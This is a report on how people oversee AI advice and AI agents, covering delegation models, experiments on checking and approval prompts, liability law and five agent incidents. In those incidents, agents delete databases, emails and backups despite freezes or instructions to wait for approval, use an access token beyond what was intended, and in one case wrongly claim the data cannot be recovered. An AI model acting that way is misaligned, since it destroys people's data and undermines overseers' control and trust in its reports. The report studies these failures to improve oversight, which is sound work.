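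People responded to the payoffs but didn't become much more accurate. Accuracy was 64.3 percent with ordinary pay, 63.2 percent with the flat bonus and 65.3 percent with the targeted one. The paper reports very low p-values, but differences this small are hard to establish with 60 people per group. Some people collected the bonus by choosing to "solve" an image and then entering the AI's answer.

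### How a better AI can make results worse

Suppose a worker has no checking ability and an efficiency of 0.8, and can do the task by hand for only 1 unit of effort. Delegating to an AI that is right 65 percent of the time gives the worker a payoff of 3.1, while doing the task by hand gives 3.5. So the worker does it by hand and succeeds 75 percent of the time.

Now suppose the AI's accuracy improves to 70 percent. Delegating is worth 3.8, so the worker hands over everything, and the success rate falls to 70 percent. The employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The worker switches when the AI reaches about 68 percent accuracy, but the employer's payoff doesn't return to 7.2 until accuracy reaches about 74 percent.

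The same upgrade helps the employer when staff were already delegating work without checking it. For the weak checker in the table, it would raise the employer's payoff from 4.9 to 6.2. So an employer can gain or lose from a better AI, depending on how many of its staff were still doing the work themselves.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier field experiment, found a similar pattern. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' math ability. Some had an AI that was right about 85 percent of the time, others had one that was right about 75 percent, and they knew which they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged the applicants less accurately.

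This result came mainly from experienced recruiters. They could improve on the weaker AI's advice, but they did worse than inexperienced recruiters with a third version that gave perfect predictions, apparently because they kept overriding it. This is another case where experience helped with a poor system and hurt with a very good one, which is hard to explain if better AI simply makes everyone lazy.

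Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a milder loss of effort. Online participants checking factual statements put in 9 to 11 percent less effort when they could see an AI's assessment, but this barely reduced the quality of their own judgments.

Workers also have less reason to check a more accurate AI, because it makes fewer errors. At 65 percent accuracy, the workers in the table would check if their α were above 0.18, but at 95 percent they would need an α above 1.25, which is beyond the range in the paper's charts. Unchecked work would then succeed far more often than the workers do alone, so skipping the check may be fine for routine tasks, but it is more worrying if the few remaining errors are very harmful.

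### Paying people to care more

The weak checker delegates because they care less about the result than the employer does. If they had the employer's stakes but still bore all the effort, they would narrowly prefer to do the task by hand (a payoff of 5.0, against 4.9 for delegating).

That gap is harder to close with a bonus. Huang and colleagues consider an employer who gives the worker 1 unit of its own benefit from each success. Workers who can't check then work by hand if their efficiency is above 0.70, rather than 0.72, so the bonus changes the behavior of very few people. The employer gains from those few. But the weak checker in the table still delegates without checking, and the employer's payoff falls from 4.9 to 4.25 because it pays the bonus. The strong checker checks a little more, but not enough to cover the cost of the bonus.

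Accuracy bonuses also get more expensive as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of checking grows without limit as AI errors become rare. For simple schemes such as a fixed reward per correct answer, it grows at least in proportion to one over the error rate.

When people are rewarded for correct answers, most of the reward is for answers the AI would have gotten right anyway. Suppose effort *e* catches a fraction *e* of the errors and costs e²/2. Getting someone to catch half the errors then takes a reward of 5 units per correct answer when the AI errs 10 percent of the time, and 50 units when it errs 1 percent.

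An employer that can observe checking can pay for it directly. In the model, a reward covering a fifth of the cost of checking lowers the ability at which the workers in the table start to check from 0.18 to 0.14. The weak checker, whose ability (α) is 0.1, still wouldn't check. Even if the employer covered the whole cost and this worker made the maximum effort, they would catch only 17 percent of errors and succeed 69 percent of the time, which is less often than by hand. The employer's payoff would be 4.7, slightly lower than with no checking. Rewards can motivate workers to check, but a worker who can't recognize the errors needs a different kind of help.

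### What overestimating the AI adds

So far, the workers have known exactly how good the AI is. If they overestimate it, they delegate more and check less. Suppose the worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and no checking ability believes the AI is right 70 percent of the time when the true figure is 65. They delegate, expecting a payoff of 3.8, but get 3.1, less than the 3.5 they would have gotten by hand. Their success rate falls from 75 to 65 percent, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 4.9.

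In this model, access to AI never lowers a worker's own expected payoff if the worker's beliefs are accurate, because the worker can always ignore the AI. But both the worker and the employer can end up worse off if those beliefs are false.

The same mistake barely affects strong checkers. The one in the table would catch 68 percent of errors instead of 70, and succeed about 83 percent of the time either way. Underestimating the AI can even help the employer if it leads a weak checker to keep doing the work by hand, but it also discourages delegation by strong checkers who would have gained from it.

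### One radiologist's data

Huang and colleagues also show how the model's numbers could come from real data. Their illustration uses one radiologist's chest X-ray readings from the radiology experiment described earlier, in which AI predictions did not improve average performance. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) counts 227 radiologists across the three main designs in that dataset, including 33 in the design that Huang and colleagues use.

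The paper counted a case as a success only if the reading matched the experts on all 14 conditions. On 38 cases, the radiologist succeeded 44.7 percent of the time alone, the AI 36.8 percent, and the radiologist with AI 39.5 percent. From these rates, the paper estimates that the radiologist caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors and had a checking ability of 0.108. Under its model, this radiologist should work alone.

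These percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate of checking ability rests on the radiologist with the AI getting just one more case right than the AI alone. A difference of two cases would have more than doubled the estimate. The paper also leaves out cases where the radiologist overrode a correct AI, because its model cannot represent them. Readings with AI took longer than readings without it, and became about a third shorter only after Huang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the time spent entering results.

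Huang and colleagues present this as a way of mapping data to the model, not as a validation of it. They had to assume some of the numbers, including the employer's stakes. The radiologists in the experiment didn't choose when they saw the AI's predictions, so it can't show whether they would have delegated as the model predicts.

### Does the model describe novices?

The model treats checking ability as separate from skill at the work. The aneurysm study gives some support for this. Residents were as sure as neuroradiologists when they read the scans unaided, but the software's false alarms swayed them much more. The model predicts losses for people who are good at the work but bad at checking the AI. This might describe an accountant who keeps accurate books but can't read the script an agent wrote to update them, whereas a true novice is usually bad at both.

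Lower skill makes checking less worthwhile, since a novice who catches an error may not be able to fix it. Suppose the workers in the table succeeded only 40 percent of the time alone. Checking would then be worthwhile only if their checking ability were above 0.46, rather than 0.18. The model therefore predicts that such novices would check less, but that even unchecked delegation would raise their success rate from 40 to 65 percent.

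As AI improves, human review may more often make results worse. In the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, people working without AI were right 69 percent of the time. A much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, was right 86.4 percent of the time. Based on how participants responded to the older GPT-4o, Agarwal and colleagues predict that people who could see the newer model's assessments would be right 83.0 percent of the time. Having people review every assessment would therefore be less accurate than accepting them all. The best division of labor between people and the AI is predicted to reach 86.7 percent, barely better than the AI alone.

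This result can't occur in Huang and colleagues' model, because its workers never "correct" something that was already right. Checking can waste their time but can't lower their success rate. The model therefore makes human review look somewhat better than it is, especially for novices.

The model is also limited to a single task and ignores learning. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 percent of the flagged clots at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. As with the experienced Claude Code users, the drop could reflect justified trust or less careful checking. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others rejected almost none.

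The model also covers only workers for whom doing the task by hand is worthwhile, so it leaves out people who would never have attempted it without AI. The Tastemaker writer is one of them, since she would otherwise have had no connector. If leaving the task undone is worth nothing to either side, the employer's payoff of 4.9 from unchecked delegation is a gain. But that payoff assumes a failure costs 12 units. If a failure cost more than 26, the employer would do better to leave the task undone, even though the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time.

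## Who bears the harm when an agent errs?

In the delegation model, only the worker and the employer lose anything when the AI's work is wrong. In practice, losses can also fall on car rental firms whose records disappear, people whose email addresses leak, or a colleague who has to repair the work. None of them chose the agent or approved its actions.

### Five accidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze," which should have stopped all changes to the live system. The agent still deleted the database, which Fortune (2025) reports held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that Lemkin had written key limits in capital letters, but evidently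 nothing in the software enforced them.

The agent then wrongly said the data could not be recovered. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin eventually recovered the data himself, and Replit's chief executive promised him a refund, Gizmodo reports. Someone experienced with databases would probably have looked for a backup before believing the agent. But Lemkin's own expertise is hard to classify, since Fortune calls him both a software engineer and a tech entrepreneur.

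In December 2025, professional engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment," which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account), and argues that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can make a bad choice that a narrower role would have blocked. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable," according to The Stack.

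These experts had wide permissions, but Amazon says they did little harm. The outage affected one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost more than 200 of her own emails in February 2026 when an AI agent managing her inbox deleted them, TechBriefly (2026) reports. She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. When it started deleting emails from her main inbox, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The likely cause, according to Yue in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys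 to her emails*, is that the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the session and lost her instruction in the process.

Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes the agent as trying to delete emails, while a professor quoted by Fortune (2026) told a conference that it had deleted "her entire inbox." Either way, Yue knew better than anyone which emails mattered, knew a great deal about how AI goes wrong, and saw the mistake as it happened. Noticing an error like this helps only if the overseer can still stop or undo it.

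In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have stepped in. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, and the PocketOS team hadn't realized the token allowed this. (Some of these details come from the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong.) Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's system wiped the backups along with the database. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted PocketOS's customers.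 PocketOS eventually got the data back.

The remaining case is a leak at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Matt Schlicht, who runs the tech company Octane AI, built it and announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reports that the firm's researchers browsed the site like ordinary users and within minutes found a database key in its public code. Such a key is safe to publish if the database limits what each visitor can see, a setting called row-level security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports that Moltbook lacked this setting, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in the database.

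According to Neowin, the exposed data included 1.5 million tokens that would let a stranger impersonate any agent on the site, over 35,000 owners' email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. On a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss, John Carlin observes that AI-written code tends to leave out basic protections that an experienced programmer would include. Schlicht seems to have supervised this project much as the Tastemaker writer supervised hers, though he may well be able to read code.

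| Accident | Overseer | Where knowledge could have helped | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Entrepreneur | Afterwards, in finding the rollback | Lemkin, with a promised refund |
| Amazon | Cloud engineers | Beforehand, in narrowing the role | Amazon, and any customers who needed the service |
| OpenClaw | AI alignment director | Beforehand, in limiting what the agent could delete | Yue |
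| PocketOS | Software founder | Beforehand, in checking the token and keeping a separate backup | PocketOS and car rental firms |
| Moltbook | Tech executive who wrote no code | Before launch, in reviewing the database settings | People whose data was open |

Moltbook was the only case in which the overseer could inspect finished work before the damage was done. In the four deletions, the agent's action itself caused the damage, so the ability to tell right output from wrong, which advice experiments measure, hardly mattered. Overseers needed to know what the agent could access and how to restore what it destroyed. Some of that knowledge is domain expertise, but even an excellent data scientist could lack it.

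### Why cases can't give accident rates

Most of these overseers had technical backgrounds, but this doesn't show that technical people have more accidents. Lemkin, Yue and Crane (the founder of PocketOS) all publicized their own accidents on social media, where technology journalists were likely to see them. Yue's lost email was news largely because of her job, and Fortune asked what hope there was for everyone else if even she struggled.

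Accidents without visible victims are easier to keep quiet. According to Gizmodo, Kiro had reportedly caused an earlier incident that went unnoticed outside AWS because it affected no customer-facing service. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS at all. Public catalogs don't solve this problem, because they are largely built from news coverage. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on the Kiro outage stores an article from The Verge, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026).

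Novices' accidents may also go unreported because nobody notices them. The Tastemaker writer learned of her open registration route only because she asked another model to review the code. If journalists reported one in ten expert accidents and one in 100 novice accidents, four expert cases and one novice case in the news would represent about 40 expert accidents and 100 novice ones.

Even a complete list of accidents wouldn't show how the accident rate varies with expertise, because nobody counts successful delegations by the supervisor's expertise. A group that has twice as many accidents as another but delegates five times as often has a lower accident rate.

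### Three ways to count the risk

Novices could be more dangerous overseers in three senses: they could do more harm per task, each of them could do more harm in a year, or as a group they could cause most of the harm. One of these can be true without the others. In the four-factor measure, harm per task leaves out how much people delegate. Harm per person includes it, and a group's share of total harm also depends on the group's size.

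In a hypothetical year at a large company, the agent errs on 10 percent of everyone's tasks, and an uncaught error normally costs $100. Experts have access to live systems, so an agent error they miss costs $20,000.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 |
| Tasks delegated per person | 10 | 50 |
| Share of errors missed | 80% | 30% |
| Uncaught errors | 720 | 150 |
| Largest single loss | $100 | $20,000 |
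| Total harm | $72,000 | $34,900 |
| Harm per task | $8.00 | $6.98 |
| Harm per person | $80 | $349 |
| Share of total harm | 67% | 33% |

Novices do slightly more harm per task than experts and account for two thirds of the total harm, but the average expert does more than four times as much harm as the average novice. A manager choosing who should supervise the next task would care about harm per task, while an insurer pricing an annual policy for one employee would care about harm per person.

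The per-task comparison depends heavily on one big accident. Without it, experts would do $3 of harm per task, and with two such accidents they would do about $11, more than novices. If the company averaged one such accident a year, a year with none, one or two would be unremarkable. A study of 5,000 expert tasks could therefore rank the groups either way by luck, which is a reason to distrust any estimate of severity based on a few disasters.

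How much delegated work comes from novices is also unclear. Suppose delegated tasks split the same way as the ChatGPT messages in the OpenAI study, 16.8 percent of which concerned another occupation's work. Tasks from another occupation would then cause most of the total harm only if each did about five times as much harm as other tasks. If generic work such as routine emails is harmless and can be excluded, their share rises to 43.5 percent, and each would need to do only about 1.3 times as much harm. The calculation is rough, but it shows that the threshold depends heavily on whether generic work is counted.

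Some jobs differ widely from the averages. Chin and Richmond found that 75 percent of designers' non-generic messages concerned another occupation's tasks, and 28 percent most closely resembled engineering work. Among people with typical message volumes, messages about another occupation's tasks made up 18.9 percent of all messages in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3 percent in those with more than 100. The difference is small, but if people in small firms turn to AI because they have no specialist to ask, they probably have no specialist to check the result either.

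### Harm to people who didn't delegate

When doctors accept an error, it can harm their patients. In the aneurysm study, residents recommended extra MRIs that patients would have undergone in real practice. The misread electrocardiograms led to treatment that some patients didn't need. Such harm could be harder to prevent if agents order the scan or the prescription themselves.

Inside a company, an expert often has to fix the errors a novice misses. Ma and colleagues describe concern about "workslop," AI-generated work that looks complete but is poor. They cite a 2025 paper in which Feiyang Xu and colleagues found that AI-assisted programming increased the maintenance burden on experienced developers. In the invented company, some of the novices' $72,000 would then be the cost of experts' time. If the company recorded who made the repairs but not who delegated the task, it could blame experts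 for errors they fixed.

An agent's error can still do harm when a colleague fixes it before it reaches a customer, because the repair may take an afternoon of the colleague's time. And if colleagues reliably fix the errors a novice misses, the novice may never find out about them and so can't learn from them.

An overseer has even less reason to consider strangers' losses than the worker in the delegation model has to consider the employer's. Tens of thousands of people could have lost control of their accounts and data, while Schlicht risked his site's reputation.

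### Who is legally responsible now

No U.S. federal statute specifically assigns the loss when an AI agent causes harm, so courts rely on contracts and on general negligence and product liability law. A user's approval doesn't by itself determine who bears the loss.

The contract between a user and a developer usually matters most in deciding which of them bears the loss. Software terms commonly disclaim responsibility for errors and cap what the company owes, so a user who loses a valuable database may receive little compensation. A refund like the one Replit promised returns only the price of the tool, however much the data was worth.

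An injured customer hasn't agreed to those terms, and the most obvious party to sue is the business that used the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. The case was a small claim about a chatbot, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But a company whose employee had approved an agent's action would probably find it even harder to deny responsibility for the result.

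In a negligence case, a court would ask whether the user took reasonable care. Courts generally judge professionals by the standards of their profession, so an engineer who approved a deletion without reading it could be more likely to be found negligent than a designer who couldn't have understood it. The designer might still have been careless to take on the task.

Huang argues that approving each operation is different from authorizing the outcome. A record of 47 approvals may not show that the user wanted the combined result. This objection is stronger for novices. An engineer who approves a command to delete a storage volume can often foresee the consequences, while a novice may only be agreeing to let the agent continue. The objection doesn't apply to the PocketOS case, since nobody seems to have approved the deletion.

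Europe's liability law also has gaps. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and recent agent incidents have renewed calls for a replacement, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, but it compensates only private individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a small company in PocketOS's position couldn't use it to recover the value of its database.

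In the US, the proposed AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, so that people could sue developers over a defective design or a failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. It is unclear whether the administration would support this, according to the law firm Leake Andersson (*Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

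The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and the bill is now a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

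A rule like this would treat the five accidents differently. PocketOS's car rental customers look like third parties, but Yue, who lost her own email, presumably doesn't. Moltbook is a harder case because the harm came from a safeguard missing from the code, and a court might not consider that an action against anyone. Developers could also argue that an action the user approved wasn't unintended. If courts accepted that, a novice's careless click could remove the rule's protection from people who never saw the approval screen.

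### Users or developers?

The argument for leaving the loss with users is that they choose the task, grant the permissions and know, or should know, whether a database is a hobby project or a company's only copy of its records. A developer usually can't tell which it is. Amazon explained its outage with the same reasoning, although it was both the user and the developer, so it had to bear the loss either way.

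The RISE Act, a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, took a similar approach to professionals. According to VentureBeat, it would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models, while doctors, lawyers and engineers kept their usual malpractice duties. This is reasonable when the user is a professional who can use the information, but it does much less for a designer supervising database code, who has no professional judgment about databases.

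Compensation can also make users careless. In the delegation model, suppose the developer covered the worker's own loss of 6 units whenever delegated work failed. The strong checker would check about half as much, catch 55 percent of the AI's errors instead of 70, and succeed 79 percent of the time instead of 83. The weak checker already doesn't check, so their behavior wouldn't change. But a worker who can't check and currently does the task by hand because it takes little effort would start delegating it and succeed 65 percent of the time instead of 75.

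But developers also influence the agent's error rate, and a fix to a model or its default permissions protects every user at once. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted two model state bills on this basis. Its strict liability bill (2026) would make developers pay for harm without proof of carelessness, void contracts that pass their liability on to others, and bar liability waivers. Its product liability bill (2026) would treat advanced AI models as products, on the grounds that developers are best placed to test them and prevent foreseeable harm.

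The product bill would also allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full loss from any responsible company and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves. After an accident like the one at PocketOS, a small car rental firm wouldn't have to work out whether PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or Railway was most at fault. But the richest company may have to pay for a mistake that was mostly someone else's, such as storing backups where one command could delete them.

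The case for developer liability seems strongest when the victim is a third party and the overseer had no realistic chance of spotting the error, and weakest when an expert loses their own data through permissions they chose to grant. If developers were liable only for harm to third parties, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, users would still bear their own losses and so have some reason to check the agent's work, although they might worry less about being sued by others.

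Users may also be unable to pay for the harm their agents cause. If each of the 35,000 Moltbook owners whose email addresses were exposed had a claim worth $100, the total would be $3.5 million. Few people who build an app with an agent in their spare time could pay that much, so holding only the user responsible would leave most of the victims with nothing.

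## Which interface designs help novices and experts catch errors?

The designs with the best results require little knowledge from the overseer. In experiments, automated reviewers blocked far more dangerous actions than people did, and people approved fewer unsafe actions when the prompt explained what an action would do. Showing overseers the agent's reasoning has helped much less. Few of these experiments compared novices with experts, so it is mostly unknown which group each design helps more.

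Interface designs should be judged by how many errors they help people catch, how much good work they lead people to reject, and how long checking takes. An interface that scared people into rejecting everything would catch every mistake but be useless.

### Showing the agent's work

Many agents display a trace, a record of their steps, reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small Microsoft Research studies of traces from a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

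In the first study, people used the agent's existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer.

The second study compared three types of summary of an agent's finished work. Participants identified 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They took about 525 seconds per task with the checklist and about 390 with the other two. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

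People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan, visit the right website and still read the wrong price. The Tastemaker writer made a similar mistake with Claude's reasoning.

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the trace and linked each item to its evidence. Participants judged four outputs with this display and four with the original, and half of the outputs were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73 percent with the original to 77 percent with the new display. However, the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 errors with each display, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct outputs.

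The new display did save time for people who caught an error, who took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 before. But those who missed one were more confident in their wrong judgment, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a check mark too. With so few participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

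None of the three studies compared people with different levels of domain expertise, and the tasks required little expertise, since anyone can look up the price of an aquarium ticket. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the relevant line of code makes checking easier for an engineer, but not much easier for someone who can't read code.

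The timing of checks also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Participants finished 13.5 percent faster when the agent paused for confirmation during the task than when they checked only at the end, and 81 percent preferred the pauses. If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of 20, a person who checks after step 5 has two steps to redo, while one who checks at the end may have up to 17. These results are about time and preference, so they don't show whether pauses help people notice more errors or help novices more than experts.

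### Letting the AI decline to answer

An AI that is often wrong on certain cases could leave those cases to the user. Under the break-even formula, it should do this when its chance of error is above the user's break-even rate. In the earlier invented example, experts had the lower break-even rate, so the AI should leave more cases to them.

But declining to give advice also changes how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For each one, participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group always got advice. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and then saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's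 recommendation on those two.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses is statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts alone is not. Constant advice seems to have made the self-rated experts less willing to accept it. Among those whose own answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent over the session when the AI always advised, but rose from 61 to 67 percent when it sometimes declined to advise.

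Self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined. Wolczynski and colleagues believe this explains the effect, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect has some other cause.

This experiment can't show whether declining helps people catch errors, because all the advice was correct. If the AI were sometimes wrong, the same change could lead confident people to accept more mistakes. The result is also about confidence rather than skill, since people's accuracy on the decisions didn't predict how they responded.

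The AI in the experiment declined at random, but a real one would ideally decline when it was unsure. That would warn a novice and give them a reason to ask someone else. In the aquarium task, a message saying that the agent couldn't find the youth price would have been more useful than its estimate.

### Keeping the person's answer separate

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative to showing people the AI's answer. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

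Suppose there are two possible answers and each person is independently right with probability *p*. When the AI is right, the method fails only if both people are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². When the AI is wrong, the method succeeds only if both people are right, which has probability *p*². If *p* is 70 percent, the method succeeds 91 percent of the time when the AI is right and 49 percent of the time when it is wrong. One person working alone would catch 70 percent of the AI's errors.

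Berger and colleagues tested the method by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgments from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfake videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. But it caught fewer of the AI's errors. It was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, which was 77 percent of the time, and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the method would do more harm than advice if accepting a wrong AI answer were about three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

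In the five datasets that allowed a comparison by skill, the least accurate third of people gained 8 points over AI advice and the most accurate third gained 1.9. The least accurate third gained 17 points when someone from the top third broke the tie, but lost about 1 point when the tie-breaker was also from the bottom third. An organization could have novices answer first and call an expert only when they disagree with the AI. Such disagreements occurred in 22 to 49 percent of cases across the ten datasets, so this could still take up much of the expert's time.

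The method does badly when people know very little. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. On this task, three versions of AI advice with explanations beat the method.

It is also hard to apply to open-ended agent work, because a person and an agent will never write the same report, and few people would do the whole task themselves just to compare. They could still make a small estimate first, such as writing down roughly what a total should be before opening the agent's spreadsheet. An expert's estimate would usually be more useful than a novice's.

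### Do people read approval prompts?

In the largest experiment, most people did not read approval prompts carefully enough to catch a dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

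An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. People caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't break the results down by expertise or say how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in this test. Since August 2026, automated review has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

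Experienced people also skim permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 percent said they read the requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time.

People may pay more attention to plans than to permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably just requests for changes. A plan also lets people correct a wrong goal before the agent acts.

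Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if it contains the information needed to catch the error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, notes that prompts show commands rather than their effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run, so even an expert can't judge the request without opening the file.

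*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested better prompts on 80 volunteers. Each person used one of four designs to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent then asked to send a harmless-looking file built from the raw invoices.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
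|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence probably helped further, but the adjusted effect was a 7.9-point reduction with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 of those unsafe requests whether or not the design stated the consequence.

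Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary use. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, the best prompt would stop about three more unsafe actions than the shortest one, but users would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. Detailed prompts therefore make the most sense for a small number of serious actions. Hossain and colleagues don't split their results by expertise, but a plain statement of consequences could help novices most, because it doesn't require them to understand the command.

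#### Rules set in advance

Standing rules could reduce prompts, but they don't necessarily make people safer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated day of email and travel, in which seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading bank transactions and buying an airport lounge pass.

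People who approved every action individually blocked 60 percent of the seven actions. When an AI reviewer handled safe actions and referred the rest to the user, people blocked 54 percent. People who set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 40 percent. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about.

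The AI reviewer referred all seven extra actions to the user, and users still approved 46 percent of them. An automated check that hands the decision back to the user can therefore fail even when it identifies every problem. But not all of these approvals were mistakes, since a user might be happy for the agent to call the airport even without having asked it to. Yan tested no software professionals, so the study can't show whether they would write better rules.

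### Forcing a first guess or a pause

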